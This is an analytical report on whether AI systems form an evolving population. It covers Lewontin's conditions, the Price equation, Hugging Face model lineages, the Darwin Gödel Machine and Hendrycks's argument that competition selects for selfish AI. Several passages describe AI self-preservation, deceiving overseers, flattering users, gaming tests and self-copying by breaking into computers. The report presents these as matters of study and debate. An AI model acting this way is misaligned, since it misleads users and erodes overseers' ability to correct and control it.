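# Whether AI should be evaluated as an evolutionary force on human society

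## What the question asks and what evolution requires

Evolution by natural selection is change in a population that happens because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. Charles Darwin proposed it in 1859 to explain plants and animals, and scholars have since used it to study ideas, economies and even the cosmos. Since about 2023, some biologists, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that it also applies to artificial intelligence (AI). Developers and users copy AI systems, the copies differ from one another, and some kinds spread much further than others. If they are right, what AI becomes will depend partly on which kinds spread, and the result may be something no designer chose. Critics answer that people decide which AI systems to copy, so cattle breeding is a better comparison than evolution in the wild.

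The central quantity in evolutionary theory is fitness, the expected number of copies or descendants that a variant leaves. Evolutionary calculations use only this expected number, though the everyday word suggests health or merit. The philosophers Matthen and Ariew (2002) use "vernacular fitness" for something close to the everyday sense, an organism's overall competitive advantage traceable to its heritable traits. A chain letter that nobody enjoys has high fitness if enough people forward it, and an AI system has high fitness if people copy it widely, whether or not it benefits anyone.

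### Three claims under one phrase

People who call AI an "evolutionary force" on human society may mean any of three things, and an argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for the others.

They may mean that AI systems are themselves an evolving population, which this report calls the population claim. If this claim is true, the assistants of ten years from now will descend from the ones that people copy most today.

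They may instead mean that AI changes the selection acting on human institutions, culture and genes. In this pressure claim, those are the things that evolve. Firms that use AI well might take customers from firms that use it badly. Customs that are easy to maintain with an AI system's help might crowd out customs that are not. AI companions could even affect who has children.

Or they may mean that humans and AI could merge into one unit of selection (the merger claim). In one common sense, a unit of selection is whatever selection acts on directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* calls such a unit an "interactor", a term the philosopher David Hull introduced in 1980 for an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, so that some such entities leave more copies than others. A wolf is an interactor, but its lungs are not, because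 they do not compete separately from the wolf. On the merger claim, a person or a firm would one day form a single interactor with its AI, and the AI alone would be like one of the wolf's lungs.

None of these claims entails another. There is already a small real case in which only the population claim holds. In *Artificial Life*, an early essay on self-reproducing machines and software, Farmer and Belin (1991) describe VENUS, a simulation in which short computer programs mutate and compete for space in a computer's memory. Each memory location receives "resources" at a steady rate, and a program needs enough of them nearby to run. When the supply was rich, simple programs that copied themselves emerged from the starting mixture without anyone writing them. The programs could not leave the simulation, so they could evolve without affecting any firm, custom or human gene.

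The pressure claim can hold on its own. Suppose one company sells identical copies of one model to the whole world and never updates it. The AI systems do not vary, so there can be no selection among them. Yet firms whose work happens to suit the model will still grow at the expense of firms whose work does not.

The merger claim requires a more contrived example. In it, every family owns an identical assistant, which passes to the children and cannot survive outside a family, and owning one multiplies every family's number of descendants by the same factor. Each family and its assistant then reproduce or die out as a unit. The assistants do not vary, so they are not evolving, and the relative success of different human traits is unchanged. A real merger would almost certainly alter the relative success of those traits, but the example is coherent, which is enough to show that the merger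 claim needs its own evidence.

### From Butler to the present debate

The comparison between machines and species is almost as old as Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a historical chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about evolving machines, traces what may be the first such comparison to a July 1860 review of Darwin by his American colleague Asa Gray. Gray's example was the boat. Builders add a new rig or rudder, users keep the best sort for each purpose, and the forms in between go out of use. Gray also recognized that the comparison was incomplete, since boats do not "engender" other boats.

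Three years later Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, argued that people fill this gap. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), which he signed "Cellarius" and sent to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, proposed that machines are selected by their usefulness to humans, as animals and plants are by natural selection. People keep building the useful machines and abandon the others. Butler gave the example of small watches, which descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He concluded that humans were "creating our own successors". He expected these successors to treat humans kindly, as farmers treat their cattle, because machines would need people to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring. He wrote that machines would always depend on humans to reproduce, but conceded a page later that they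 might develop reproductive organs, since it was in people's interest to provide them. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. It is unclear how seriously he meant any of it, and commentators still disagree on whether he was supporting Darwin or criticising him.

Butler later wrote versions of the other two claims, as *Babbage Meets Darwin* documents. In a second letter, of 1865, he described machines as extra limbs that natural selection had preserved and built into human society, and no longer as a rival species. This is close to the merger claim. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he worried that machines would "so equalise men's powers" that selection on the human body would slacken and the body would degenerate, which is the pressure claim in its genetic form. Butler set out all three ideas within nine years and treated them as distinct.

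Butler's 1863 mechanism depended on people choosing among machines. In a talk of about 1867, Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, imagined a learning machine that could make others like itself, with slight accidental differences. The machines best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest, so natural selection would follow without anyone choosing. Hardly anyone outside a Cambridge discussion club heard the argument, which did not appear in print until 1994.

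Software that copied itself was already in circulation when Farmer and Belin wrote. In the autumn of 1988 a computer virus had spread across the ARPA network, an ancestor of the internet, and halted computing at many universities and national laboratories. Farmer and Belin noted that viruses reproduced and could be arranged in a family tree, but that random changes to their code nearly always broke them. Viruses evolved mainly because human programmers rewrote them. Farmer and Belin expected that people would at first modify the "genomes" of artificial organisms for commercial purposes, much as engineers revise the blueprints of cars, and that the organisms would later take control of the genome themselves. They thought economic and political pressure would drive this process whether or not anyone studied it, and that it would take fifty to a hundred years.

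They also expected it to be fast because artificial organisms could pass on acquired traits, an argument that recurs throughout the later debate. In Lamarckian evolution, named after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, offspring inherit what their parents acquired, so a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked calves. Giraffes actually evolve by Darwinian evolution, which doesn't work that way, but culture is Lamarckian because people teach what they have learned. An artificial organism that could edit its own code would combine the two, like a giraffe that decided its young would do better with longer necks and engineered them that way. Others in the field went further. The Los Angeles Times (1990) quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec as saying that a "genetic takeover is under way".

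The current round of the debate began with Hendrycks (2023), who argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition among companies and militaries will select for selfish AI agents. This is a version of the population claim. Harris (2026) presents another version in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, which models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide which successors get computing power. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) ask whether humans will keep the breeder's role. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) start from Butler's guess that dependent machines would be kind. They put both AI systems and people under selection, so their model combines the population and pressure claims. They also count Rainey and Hochberg (2025) among those who consider whether humans and AI might form a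 new kind of evolutionary partnership, which is a version of the merger claim.

### What natural selection requires

All of these writers assume that evolutionary theory also applies outside biology. The usual justification is *The Units of Selection* (1970), in which the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions: individuals in a population differ (variation), the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in reproduction), and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect those rates (heredity). Wherever all three of Lewontin's conditions, as they are now known, hold, the make-up of the population will tend to change.

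Applying them to AI requires saying what the individuals and the families are. The individuals are instances, which are single running copies of an AI system. The families are lineages, which are lines of ancestors and descendants. A lineage might include a base model, the versions developers made by training it further on a narrower task, and the smaller models they trained to imitate it. A lineage can grow because people run more instances of the same model or because they derive more new models from it, and counting instances can give quite a different result from counting models.

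Lewontin's conditions require a correlation between parent and offspring, but they don't require DNA or any other particular mechanism of inheritance. He named cultural inheritance as one way to get that correlation. Darwin did not know how heredity worked, and Hendrycks points out that biologists recognised the role of DNA only decades after Darwin's book. Natural selection doesn't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under natural selection if one divides faster.

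Lewontin also described an experiment in which RNA evolved in a test tube, with no cells or intentions involved. Spiegelman and his colleagues combined the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies RNA, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme occasionally made mistakes in copying. With a chemical inhibitor in the tube, the original type needed 4.1 minutes to double in number, while a resistant mutant needed 2.0. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every 1.0 minutes. The mutant had an advantage only when the inhibitor was present, so a variant's fitness depends on its environment. Likewise, a trait that spreads among AI systems under one set of prices, laws and users may stop spreading under another.

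Lewontin's third condition, as he worded it in 1970, was that fitness itself must be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows that this is stricter than necessary, because it is enough for the trait to be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller. This is true even if height makes no difference to success in that generation, so that fitness has not passed from parent to child. A feature that made one year's AI assistants popular can likewise persist in their successors after users have stopped caring about it.

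Godfrey-Smith also argues that variation need not be random. Natural selection can act on variants that someone designed, although it may then explain less of the result because the design explains more. Copying need not be exact either, as long as offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the parents' generation. He declines to separate natural from artificial selection because he thinks the distinction has no theoretical importance within biology. If he is right, people's choice of which AI systems to copy does not rule out that the systems are evolving, though it may help a good deal in predicting where their evolution will go.

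He also points out that counting offspring per parent can miss differences in how fast lineages grow. If two kinds of microbe always split in two, one every day and the other every second day, each individual of either kind leaves exactly two offspring. But after ten days, one ancestor of the fast kind has 1,024 descendants, while one of the slow kind has 32. Anyone measuring the fitness of AI lineages would therefore have to count copies per month or per year, since one developer may release several generations while another releases one. If a company shuts down its less popular models and derives no new ones from the rest, the mix of models changes, but on Godfrey-Smith's view such culling is only part of natural selection until the survivors leave descendants.

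On Lewontin's account, any entity that varies, reproduces and inherits traits can evolve, so selection can act at several levels at once. A variant can gain at one level and lose at another. Lewontin's example is a variant known as "red" in the mould *Aspergillus*. Inside the mould, the red hereditary particles displace the normal ones, but a mould that carries only red particles dies, so the two kinds persist in a balance. Similarly, an AI variant could spread among AI systems while the firms that rely on it fail.

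The population claim is often confused with an analogy between training a single model and the evolution of the human species. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model step by step towards a higher score on some objective. Evolution similarly shaped human brains towards leaving more descendants, yet people ended up with desires, such as the taste for sweets, that can work against that outcome. The analogy is about whether a mind ends up wanting what the process that formed it rewarded. It doesn't require competition between models and could hold even if there were only one AI system in the world. The population claim is about what happens among many systems after people begin to copy them. Farmer and Belin's list of the properties of life attributes the ability to evolve to lineages rather than individual organisms. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) similarly distinguishes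 learning that improves an individual's performance from learning whose results its descendants inherit. Training can supply variation and heredity to an evolving population, but by itself it is not selection among reproducing systems, and evidence that training produces unintended goals is not evidence that competition does.

### The Price equation

An observer can use Lewontin's conditions to judge when to expect selection, but not to measure how much of an observed change selection accounts for. With AI, this is usually disputed because developers also change their systems deliberately. The Price equation, which George Price published in its general form in 1972, separates the two contributions. In this equation, the change in a population's average trait equals the change due to some types leaving more copies than others, plus the change due to descendants differing from their parents.

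The derivation is short, and what follows keeps closely to the version in Harris. Let $x_n$ be the share of type $n$ in the population, $f_n$ its fitness and $z_n$ the value of some trait in that type. The trait can be anything measurable. The population averages are

$$\bar f=\sum_n x_n f_n,\qquad \bar z=\sum_n x_n z_n .$$

Now let each type leave its copies. A type with above-average fitness gains share, and the share of type $n$ becomes

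$$x_n^{\text{sel}}=\frac{f_n}{\bar f}\,x_n .$$

The descendants of type $n$ may differ from their parents. Write $z'_n$ for their average trait. The new population average is then $\sum_n x_n^{\text{sel}}z'_n$. Subtract the old average, then add and subtract $\sum_n x_n^{\text{sel}}z_n$, and the change falls into two parts:

$$\Delta\bar z=\sum_n\left(x_n^{\text{sel}}-x_n\right)z_n+\sum_n x_n^{\text{sel}}\left(z'_n-z_n\right).$$

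The first sum is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait, because relative fitness, $f_n/\bar f$, averages to 1. So

$$\Delta\bar z=\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\,z\right)+\sum_n x_n^{\text{sel}}\left(z'_n-z_n\right).$$

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when types with more of the trait leave more copies. The remaining sum is the transmission term, which covers every change between parent and offspring, from random mutation to thorough redesign.

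An invented example shows how the two work. Suppose 80% of the AI assistants in use are compliant, meaning they do the task and stop. The other 20% are attention-seeking and try to keep the user talking. Each compliant assistant leaves 1.0 copies in the next round and each attention-seeking one leaves 1.5, perhaps because whoever orders the next batch sees longer conversations as a sign of success. Developers then retrain 30% of the attention-seeking assistants' copies to be compliant.

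| | Share at the start | Copies left by each | Share after selection | Share after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 80% | 1.0 | 72.7% | 80.9% |
| Attention-seeking | 20% | 1.5 | 27.3% | 19.1% |

Average fitness is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1, so selection alone raises the attention-seeking share from 20% to 0.3/1.1, or 27.3%. The trait has the value 1 in attention-seeking assistants and 0 in compliant ones, so its average equals the attention-seeking share, and the selection term is +7.3 percentage points. Retraining lowers the average trait value among the descendants of attention-seeking assistants from 1 to 0.7, so the transmission term is 0.273 × (0.7 − 1), or −8.2 points. The two terms sum to −0.9 points, which brings the share to 19.1%.

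Attention-seeking assistants left 50% more copies than their rivals and still lost ground. If the retraining rate had been 20% instead of 30%, their share would have risen to 21.8%. The break-even rate is 26.7%. Whether selection or deliberate redesign is stronger therefore depends on the size of each effect, and general remarks about the power of markets or engineers cannot settle it.

If the round is repeated without retraining, the attention-seeking share passes 93% after ten rounds. With retraining at 30%, the share falls but levels off at 10%. This happens because average fitness drops towards 1.0 as the type becomes rarer, which increases the type's relative advantage. Biologists call this kind of equilibrium mutation-selection balance. To eliminate the type, developers would have to convert at least a third of its descendants in every round.

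Selection alone also raises average fitness in the example, from 1.10 copies to 1.14. Harris uses the Price equation to derive Fisher's fundamental theorem, the general result that average fitness never falls if offspring do not differ from their parents. Higher fitness means the assistants have become better at getting copied, but their users may be having worse conversations.

Okasha and Otsuka stress in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* that the equation is a statistical identity. It holds for any population, and we can read its terms as causes only if we make substantive assumptions about what causes what. The example assumes that attention-seeking earns the extra copies. In real data, the same covariance could appear because attention-seeking models happened to come installed on a popular phone. The selection term would still be +7.3 points, but making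 the assistants less attention-seeking would not slow their spread.

The equation also doesn't specify who controls selection or transmission. In the example, the customers' habits drive selection and the developers control transmission. For AI systems that design their successors, Harris assumes nearly the reverse: people control fitness by deciding which programs get computing power, and the programs determine how each successor differs from its parent.

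## Whether AI systems form an evolving population

Whether AI systems form an evolving population depends on what counts as an individual, which is less clear for AI than for rabbits. The individual could be a file, a running program, a modified version, a configured agent or a brand, and Lewontin's three conditions (variation, heredity and differences in reproduction) can hold for one of these and fail for another.

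### What the individual would be

One candidate is a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces and that determines how the model responds. Copies of the file are exact, so heredity is perfect, and people copy some files millions of times and others hardly at all. Selection can therefore change which weights are most common, but exact copying produces no new variants. New base models do, but a company that trains one from scratch starts from random numbers rather than from an earlier model's weights. The new model has ancestors only in the sense that it inherits the network's design, the training code and much of the data.

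A running instance is a weaker candidate. A server starts each instance from the weights file, so two instances of one model are more like two prints from the same negative than like parent and child. They start out differing only in their instructions, and what an instance picks up during a conversation usually disappears afterward. An instance would be a parent only if it launched another instance and passed on something it had acquired. Counting instances is still a good way to measure how common a variant is.

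Fine-tuned variants fit the description of an evolving population much better. A developer who fine-tunes a model copies its weights and trains the copy on new data, so the variant starts out identical to its parent and then changes. Other developers can fine-tune that variant in turn, and although most variants have no descendants, some have hundreds.

An AI agent consists of weights, a prompt, a memory, a set of tools and sometimes adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators should ask whether the whole agent can become a lineage, because any of its parts might persist, change and spread. They cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. Such revision is only individual learning until someone, or the agent itself,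 copies the revised parts into another agent. If every new agent starts from factory settings, it inherits nothing the old one learned.

The last candidate is a product line, such as the successive versions of an assistant that a company sells under one name. Product lines differ from one another, new versions resemble earlier ones, and some lines gain users faster than others. But there are few product lines, and they rarely split in two. A lawsuit or a new chief executive can easily affect a line's success more than any inherited trait does, so evolutionary theory adds little here to an ordinary business history.

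| Candidate | Variation | Heredity | Differences in reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, between models | Exact in copies; through the recipe in new base models | Very large |
| Running instance | Slight within one model | Usually none from instance to instance | Usually none, because instances have no offspring |
| Fine-tuned variant | Yes | Strong, because the child starts from the parent's weights | Very large |
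| Agent with prompts, memory and tools | Yes | Strong if someone copies the whole configuration | Depends on the system |
| Product line | Yes, but few lines exist | Moderate | Growth in users, rarely new lines |

Fine-tuned variants and copied agents therefore fit the conditions best. Selection can act at several levels at once, so both can be evolving populations. The evidence for fine-tuned variants includes records of hundreds of thousands of them, while the clearest evidence for agents is an experiment.

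### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models for others to download and modify. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of all 1.86 million models then on the site. Many records list the model the developer started from, which let the team draw family trees. The tree founded by IBM's Granite 3.1 language model had 147 members in five generations. IBM's model had 18 children: 13 quantizations (compressed versions that store each number less precisely) and five fine-tunes. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children of their own. Some lineages elsewhere on the site ran to nearly 40 generations.

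To measure heredity, the team used each model's metadata as a stand-in for DNA. This metadata is a short structured text that lists such things as the model's task, languages, licence and software library. They turned each text into a list of word frequencies, gave rare words more weight, and calculated how closely any two lists matched. They compared parents with children, siblings with siblings, more distant relatives with one another, and random pairs. They included only fine-tunes in this part, because other models are seldom derived from quantizations and adapters.

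Relatives of every kind resembled each other more than random pairs did, which is roughly what heredity requires. Surprisingly, siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite. Suppose a model has ten traits and each child changes three of them at random. Each child then shares seven traits with the parent, but two siblings share only about five, because their changes differ. If both children instead change the same three traits in the same way, they still share seven with the parent but all ten with each other. Laufer and colleagues concluded that mutation in these families is fast and has a direction.

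Traits also tended to change in particular directions from parent to child models. Among about 320,000 parent-child pairs, 15% had different licences and 23% had different tasks. The licence changes mostly went from restrictive company licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, to permissive ones, and some apparently broke the terms of the parent's licence. A single ordering of the twenty most common licences matched the direction of 84% of the licence changes. Models that supported many languages tended to have children that listed only one or a few, usually including English. The children's documentation was about half as long as their parents'.

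These measurements compare descriptions of models rather than their weights or behaviour, which limits what they can show about the models themselves. Many developers publish their models with software that fills in the description automatically, so siblings may look alike because their makers used the same template. Sibling fine-tunes also share a metadata tag naming their parent, which the parent lacks, and this tag alone could account for some of their resemblance. Permissive licences, chiefly two of them, make up over 60% of those reported, so many unrelated pairs of models would have matching licences by chance. The records also miss some real kinship, such as that between two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5, which count as founders of separate families because the site lists each as its own base model.

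The larger gap concerns selection, which would mean that English-only models leave more copies or descendants than multilingual ones. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the shift towards English and permissive licences is a response to environmental pressures, and it may well be. But in the Price equation, a change between parent and child belongs to the transmission term. When a developer turns a multilingual model into an English one, the change therefore counts as transmission, even if market pressure prompted it.

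Models on the site differ in how much they reproduce, but their ranking depends on the measure. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most children, while the most downloaded model was a small program that detects explicit images. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), another study of the site, attributes a substantial share of downloads to derived models, with 21% going to fine-tuned models, 16% to models made by continuing the original training, and 4% to quantizations. A proper test of selection would relate one of these measures of success to an inherited trait and exclude other causes, such as the fame of the company that published the parent.

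Hugging Face also covers only models whose makers release the weights. The companies behind the most widely used commercial assistants keep the weights private, along with most records of how one version descends from another.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Agents are a clearer case, because researchers have built a population of them and recorded the creation of each one. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's older idea of a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never available in practice, so Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with testing.

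Each agent in the system is Python code wrapped around a language model. The code, which contains the agent's tools, prompts and working procedure, evolves while the language model stays fixed. The population is stored in an archive that begins with a single agent, which has one tool for running commands and another for editing files.

Each round begins with the choice of parents. Let $\alpha_i$ be the fraction of test problems that agent $i$ solves and $n_i$ the number of its children that can still edit code. The program gives the agent a weight

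$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

and draws parents at random in proportion to their weights. An agent that solves 50% of the problems and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. One that solves 20% gets 0.047, so the better agent is about ten times as likely to become a parent. Once it has nine working children, though, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are nearly level. The rule deliberately stops one family from taking over, and even poor agents keep some chance of reproducing. Nature has no general rule of this kind. A rabbit with nine offspring doesn't lose its turn.

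A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the record of a problem the parent failed to solve and suggests one general improvement. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code, and that copy is the child. One child could replace a particular string in a file, whereas its ancestors had to overwrite the whole file. Others made several attempts at a problem and used a language model to choose the best one.

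The child is then tested on ten programming problems, mainly to check whether it still works. If it does, it tries fifty more, and the most promising agents try another 140. The archive keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. About half of the children in the main experiment met those two conditions.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems from SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software, compared with 20% for the founder. That run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the best score rose from 14% to 38% on the fifty problems used during the search. The improvement held up on the full set, where the best agent scored 30.7% and the founder 14.2%. But selection on a small test favours agents that happen to suit that test, and the best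 agent scored about seven points lower on the full set than on those fifty problems.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always choose the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The founder makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; always modify the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

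The archive mattered most, since without it one bad modification handicapped every later agent. When the original agent did all the redesigning, the agents still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, and letting improved agents do it added another 11. Two of the final winner's ancestors scored below their parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

How much the agents' inherited tools helped depended heavily on the language model they ran on. The Polyglot winner had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini as its language model in the tests, and with that model its inherited tools added sixteen points to the founder's score. When the researchers switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the founder scored 32.0% and the winner 33.3%, a gain of about one point. The winner from the SWE-bench run kept a large advantage with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 59.5% to the founder's 19.0%.

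This population meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. The agents' code varies, children inherit most of it, and agents with better code are more likely to become parents. Lo and Zhao cite the system as a sign that AI may come to direct its own evolution. So far, though, its agents write the variations but cannot change the archive, the formula for choosing parents or the test. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other projects, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, whose agents can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search with a score for a clade, meaning an agent and its descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). That score is closer to biological fitness, which depends on the descendants a lineage leaves.

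### Tierra and evolution without a score

Tierra, a simulation that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, had no benchmark. Ray wrote a single 80-instruction program that copied itself, and he released it into a block of computer memory where copying sometimes went wrong. When the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, mostly the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Ray chose these rules, but he never scored programs or chose which ones would reproduce. Programs that copied themselves well became common, as in VENUS, the simulation that Farmer and Belin described.

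Parasites that nobody had designed soon appeared. They were just over half the length of Ray's original program because they had lost the instructions for copying, and they reproduced by running their neighbours' copying instructions. They spread because a shorter program takes less time to copy.

Such a parasite would not spread in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The archive rejects any agent that can't edit code, and being easier to copy wouldn't help an agent, because only its score counts in its favour. An agent could still spread by raising its score without becoming a better programmer. Zhang and colleagues read the logs of their coding runs and saw no sign of agents writing the answers to hidden tests into their code, but they warn that a test which omits safety could make unsafe behaviour worse over the generations. So both systems can produce programs their builders don't want, though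 an unwanted program spreads in Tierra by being good at getting copied and in the Darwin Gödel Machine by doing well on the test.

### What differs from biology

The most familiar difference is that acquired improvements can be inherited. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a parent's failures on a test lead directly to a better tool in its child. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, compares the initial training of language models to Lamarckian inheritance for a related reason. Expressions that people use frequently also appear frequently in the training text, so the habits of one generation of writers are built into the model from the start. He adds that a model can receive this built-in knowledge from any source, including other AI systems.

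Variation is also partly designed. Most mutations in nature are useless or harmful, and an organism's early death doesn't guide later mutations in its relatives. The engineer Eric Drexler makes this point in *The Resource Frame* (2026), an essay on how AI differs from evolved life. During training, by contrast, even a bad intermediate state of a model yields information about which way to adjust it. The diagnosis step in the Darwin Gödel Machine similarly provides information about how to change an agent. Selection is still needed, since about half of the agents' redesigned children could no longer edit code. But because of design, the transmission term in the Price equation may be large and usually points towards somebody's goal.

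The third difference is that AI developers can take a component from one lineage and put it in another with no recent common ancestor, so a family tree may not show where each component came from. Drexler contrasts this with bats, which could never have borrowed wings from birds. Bacteria are a better match for AI, because they pick up genes from unrelated bacteria, including genes for antibiotic resistance. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, an account of the work of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, uses the comparison with bacteria to explain their concern that a language model could work out which abilities it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that supplies them.

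Suppose there are ten equally common lineages of agents, and one acquires a better search tool that would let it grow 20% faster than the others. If the others can copy the tool within days, its lead soon disappears and the ten lineages stay about equal. Tracking only the lineages would show almost no evolution, even though the tool has spread from a tenth of the population to all of it. In such a case it is more useful to track the tool, and the same could be true of a prompt, an adapter or a training method.

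Developers can also merge the weights of two or more models into one child model. Laufer and colleagues liken this to sexual reproduction and found it much rarer on Hugging Face than the other ways of deriving a model. They expect that if merging becomes common, nearly all the models on the site could belong to a single connected network. An observer would then learn much less from separate family trees about where a trait came from.

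### Estep's objection

Hendrycks proposes that natural selection could give AI systems tendencies such as self-preservation. Estep grants the proposal some merit but doubts that populations of AI systems have enough of what selection normally works with. He says that several usual ingredients are absent or scarce, including truly novel variation, large populations of variants, reproduction, and life cycles that end in death.

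Mortality is the easiest of these to do without. Lewontin's conditions don't include it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine never deletes a working agent from its archive. Better agents still produce more of the new ones, which changes the make-up of the archive. Death does affect the pace of evolution, because old variants that stay available continue to take up a share of the population. A developer can also return to an old variant years later, so a retired model is not extinct if the company keeps the file.

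A stronger objection is that the population of AI systems is too small, but this depends on what is counted. A popular model may have an enormous number of running instances, but if they are identical, selection has no variation to act on. Hugging Face hosts well over a million models, which is a large population. Product lines and the most advanced base models number perhaps a few dozen. In a population that small, luck can easily outweigh a modest difference in fitness, so explaining why one of them prevailed requires evidence that an inherited trait was responsible.

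The evidence on novelty is mixed. If sibling models on Hugging Face tend to change in the same direction, selection has less variation to act on than the number of models suggests. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, every agent shared the same frozen language model, which limited what any of them could invent. Even so, the agents wrote tools that the founder lacked, and those tools made a large difference to their scores. Natural selection needs heritable differences that affect copying, and the tools qualify even if another programmer had thought of them before.

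AI systems reproduce in the sense that people copy and modify them, but most cannot reproduce on their own. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite two preprints that report AI systems copying themselves, in one case by breaking into other computers. They say that this ability did not evolve but could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Self-copying affects who controls reproduction, but Lewontin's conditions do not depend on who controls it. For example, an orchard that a farmer propagates entirely by cuttings can still change through selection.

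Estep's list is therefore a reason not to assume that AI populations evolve as strongly as wild animals do, or towards the same traits, but it doesn't show that they cannot evolve.

### Drexler's objection

Drexler disputes that AI systems are individuals in the evolutionary sense. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, which must keep themselves alive long enough to reproduce. In AI development, he argues, selection acts on parameters, architectures, training procedures and data, and developers keep whichever perform best on a task. This process does not optimise for the survival of any particular system. Many AI products have no particular system to preserve, since one request may start dozens of models that each do a small job and then stop. Drexler concludes that AI systems, unlike animals, will not develop a drive to survive by default.

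Part of Drexler's argument concerns training, and he is right that no organism struggles to survive there. But developers also decide which finished models to release, withdraw and build on. Drexler himself says that companies deploy systems according to how well they serve human purposes, which is a choice among whole systems. His other examples, architectures and training procedures, can spread between laboratories with modifications. They may also be units of selection, even though, like recipes, they have no drive to spread.

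Drexler's objection is stronger against the inference that AI systems will come to protect themselves because they evolve. Selection favours a trait only if it leads to more copies. Animals that avoid death leave more offspring, but an AI model that avoids being switched off may leave no copies, because people keep the file and do the copying. The Darwin Gödel Machine supports Drexler on this point. Its archive preserved agents regardless of anything they did to stay in existence, so its selection did not favour self-protection.

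The philosopher Maarten Boudry claims in *What Does AI Want?* that once a language model is in use, its future spread doesn't depend at all on how successfully it deceives anyone. This is too strong as a general claim. If a model flatters its users, and the company bases the next version on it because those users are satisfied, then the flattery has helped the lineage spread. The model doesn't have to know or care about this. Boudry himself reasons the same way about genes, which he says have "interests" because their future frequency depends on their effects, even though they intend nothing.

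Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* offers a way to study this without deciding what counts as an organism. It looks at cognitive patterns, which are tendencies in how an AI system processes information and chooses what to do. A researcher diagrams what a pattern causes and checks whether any of those effects make the pattern more likely to persist in the systems people use. During training, a tendency to pass tests would clearly have such effects, and a tendency to look good to whoever writes the tests might too. A desire for a long life would be more likely to persist only if it changed something that the selection process responds to. Applying this method to a deployed assistant would require the company's records of which versions it kept, which it dropped, and how users influenced those decisions.

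## The argument that competition selects for selfish AI

AI systems could evolve without becoming dangerous, so showing that they form an evolving population doesn't yet give anyone a reason to worry. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, tries to supply the reason. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions, so natural selection acts on them.
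2. Competition among companies and militaries makes this selection strong, and it may overpower developers' efforts to make AI safe.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and the conditions under which it favours altruism will not hold between AI systems and people.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to act against human interests.

The first premise is the easiest to accept, because fine-tuned models and copied agents already satisfy it. Hendrycks treats the strength of the selection as the open question. He thinks it depends on how fast AI systems adapt, how many different ones there are, and how hard their makers compete.

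### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps spread a system's own information at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. Male lions know nothing about genes, but they kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. By one estimate, these killings account for a quarter of all cub deaths. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual, but the act is selfish in terms of information because it protects the queen and sisters who share her genetic information. By the same reasoning, Hendrycks usually calls an AI system selfish if it helps other AI systems but not people.

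The category of selfish AI is very broad here. It includes AI systems that deceive their overseers, plead not to be turned off, get their users addicted, or do a job so well that they replace a worker. The last criterion would also cover earlier labor-saving machines, such as the power loom.

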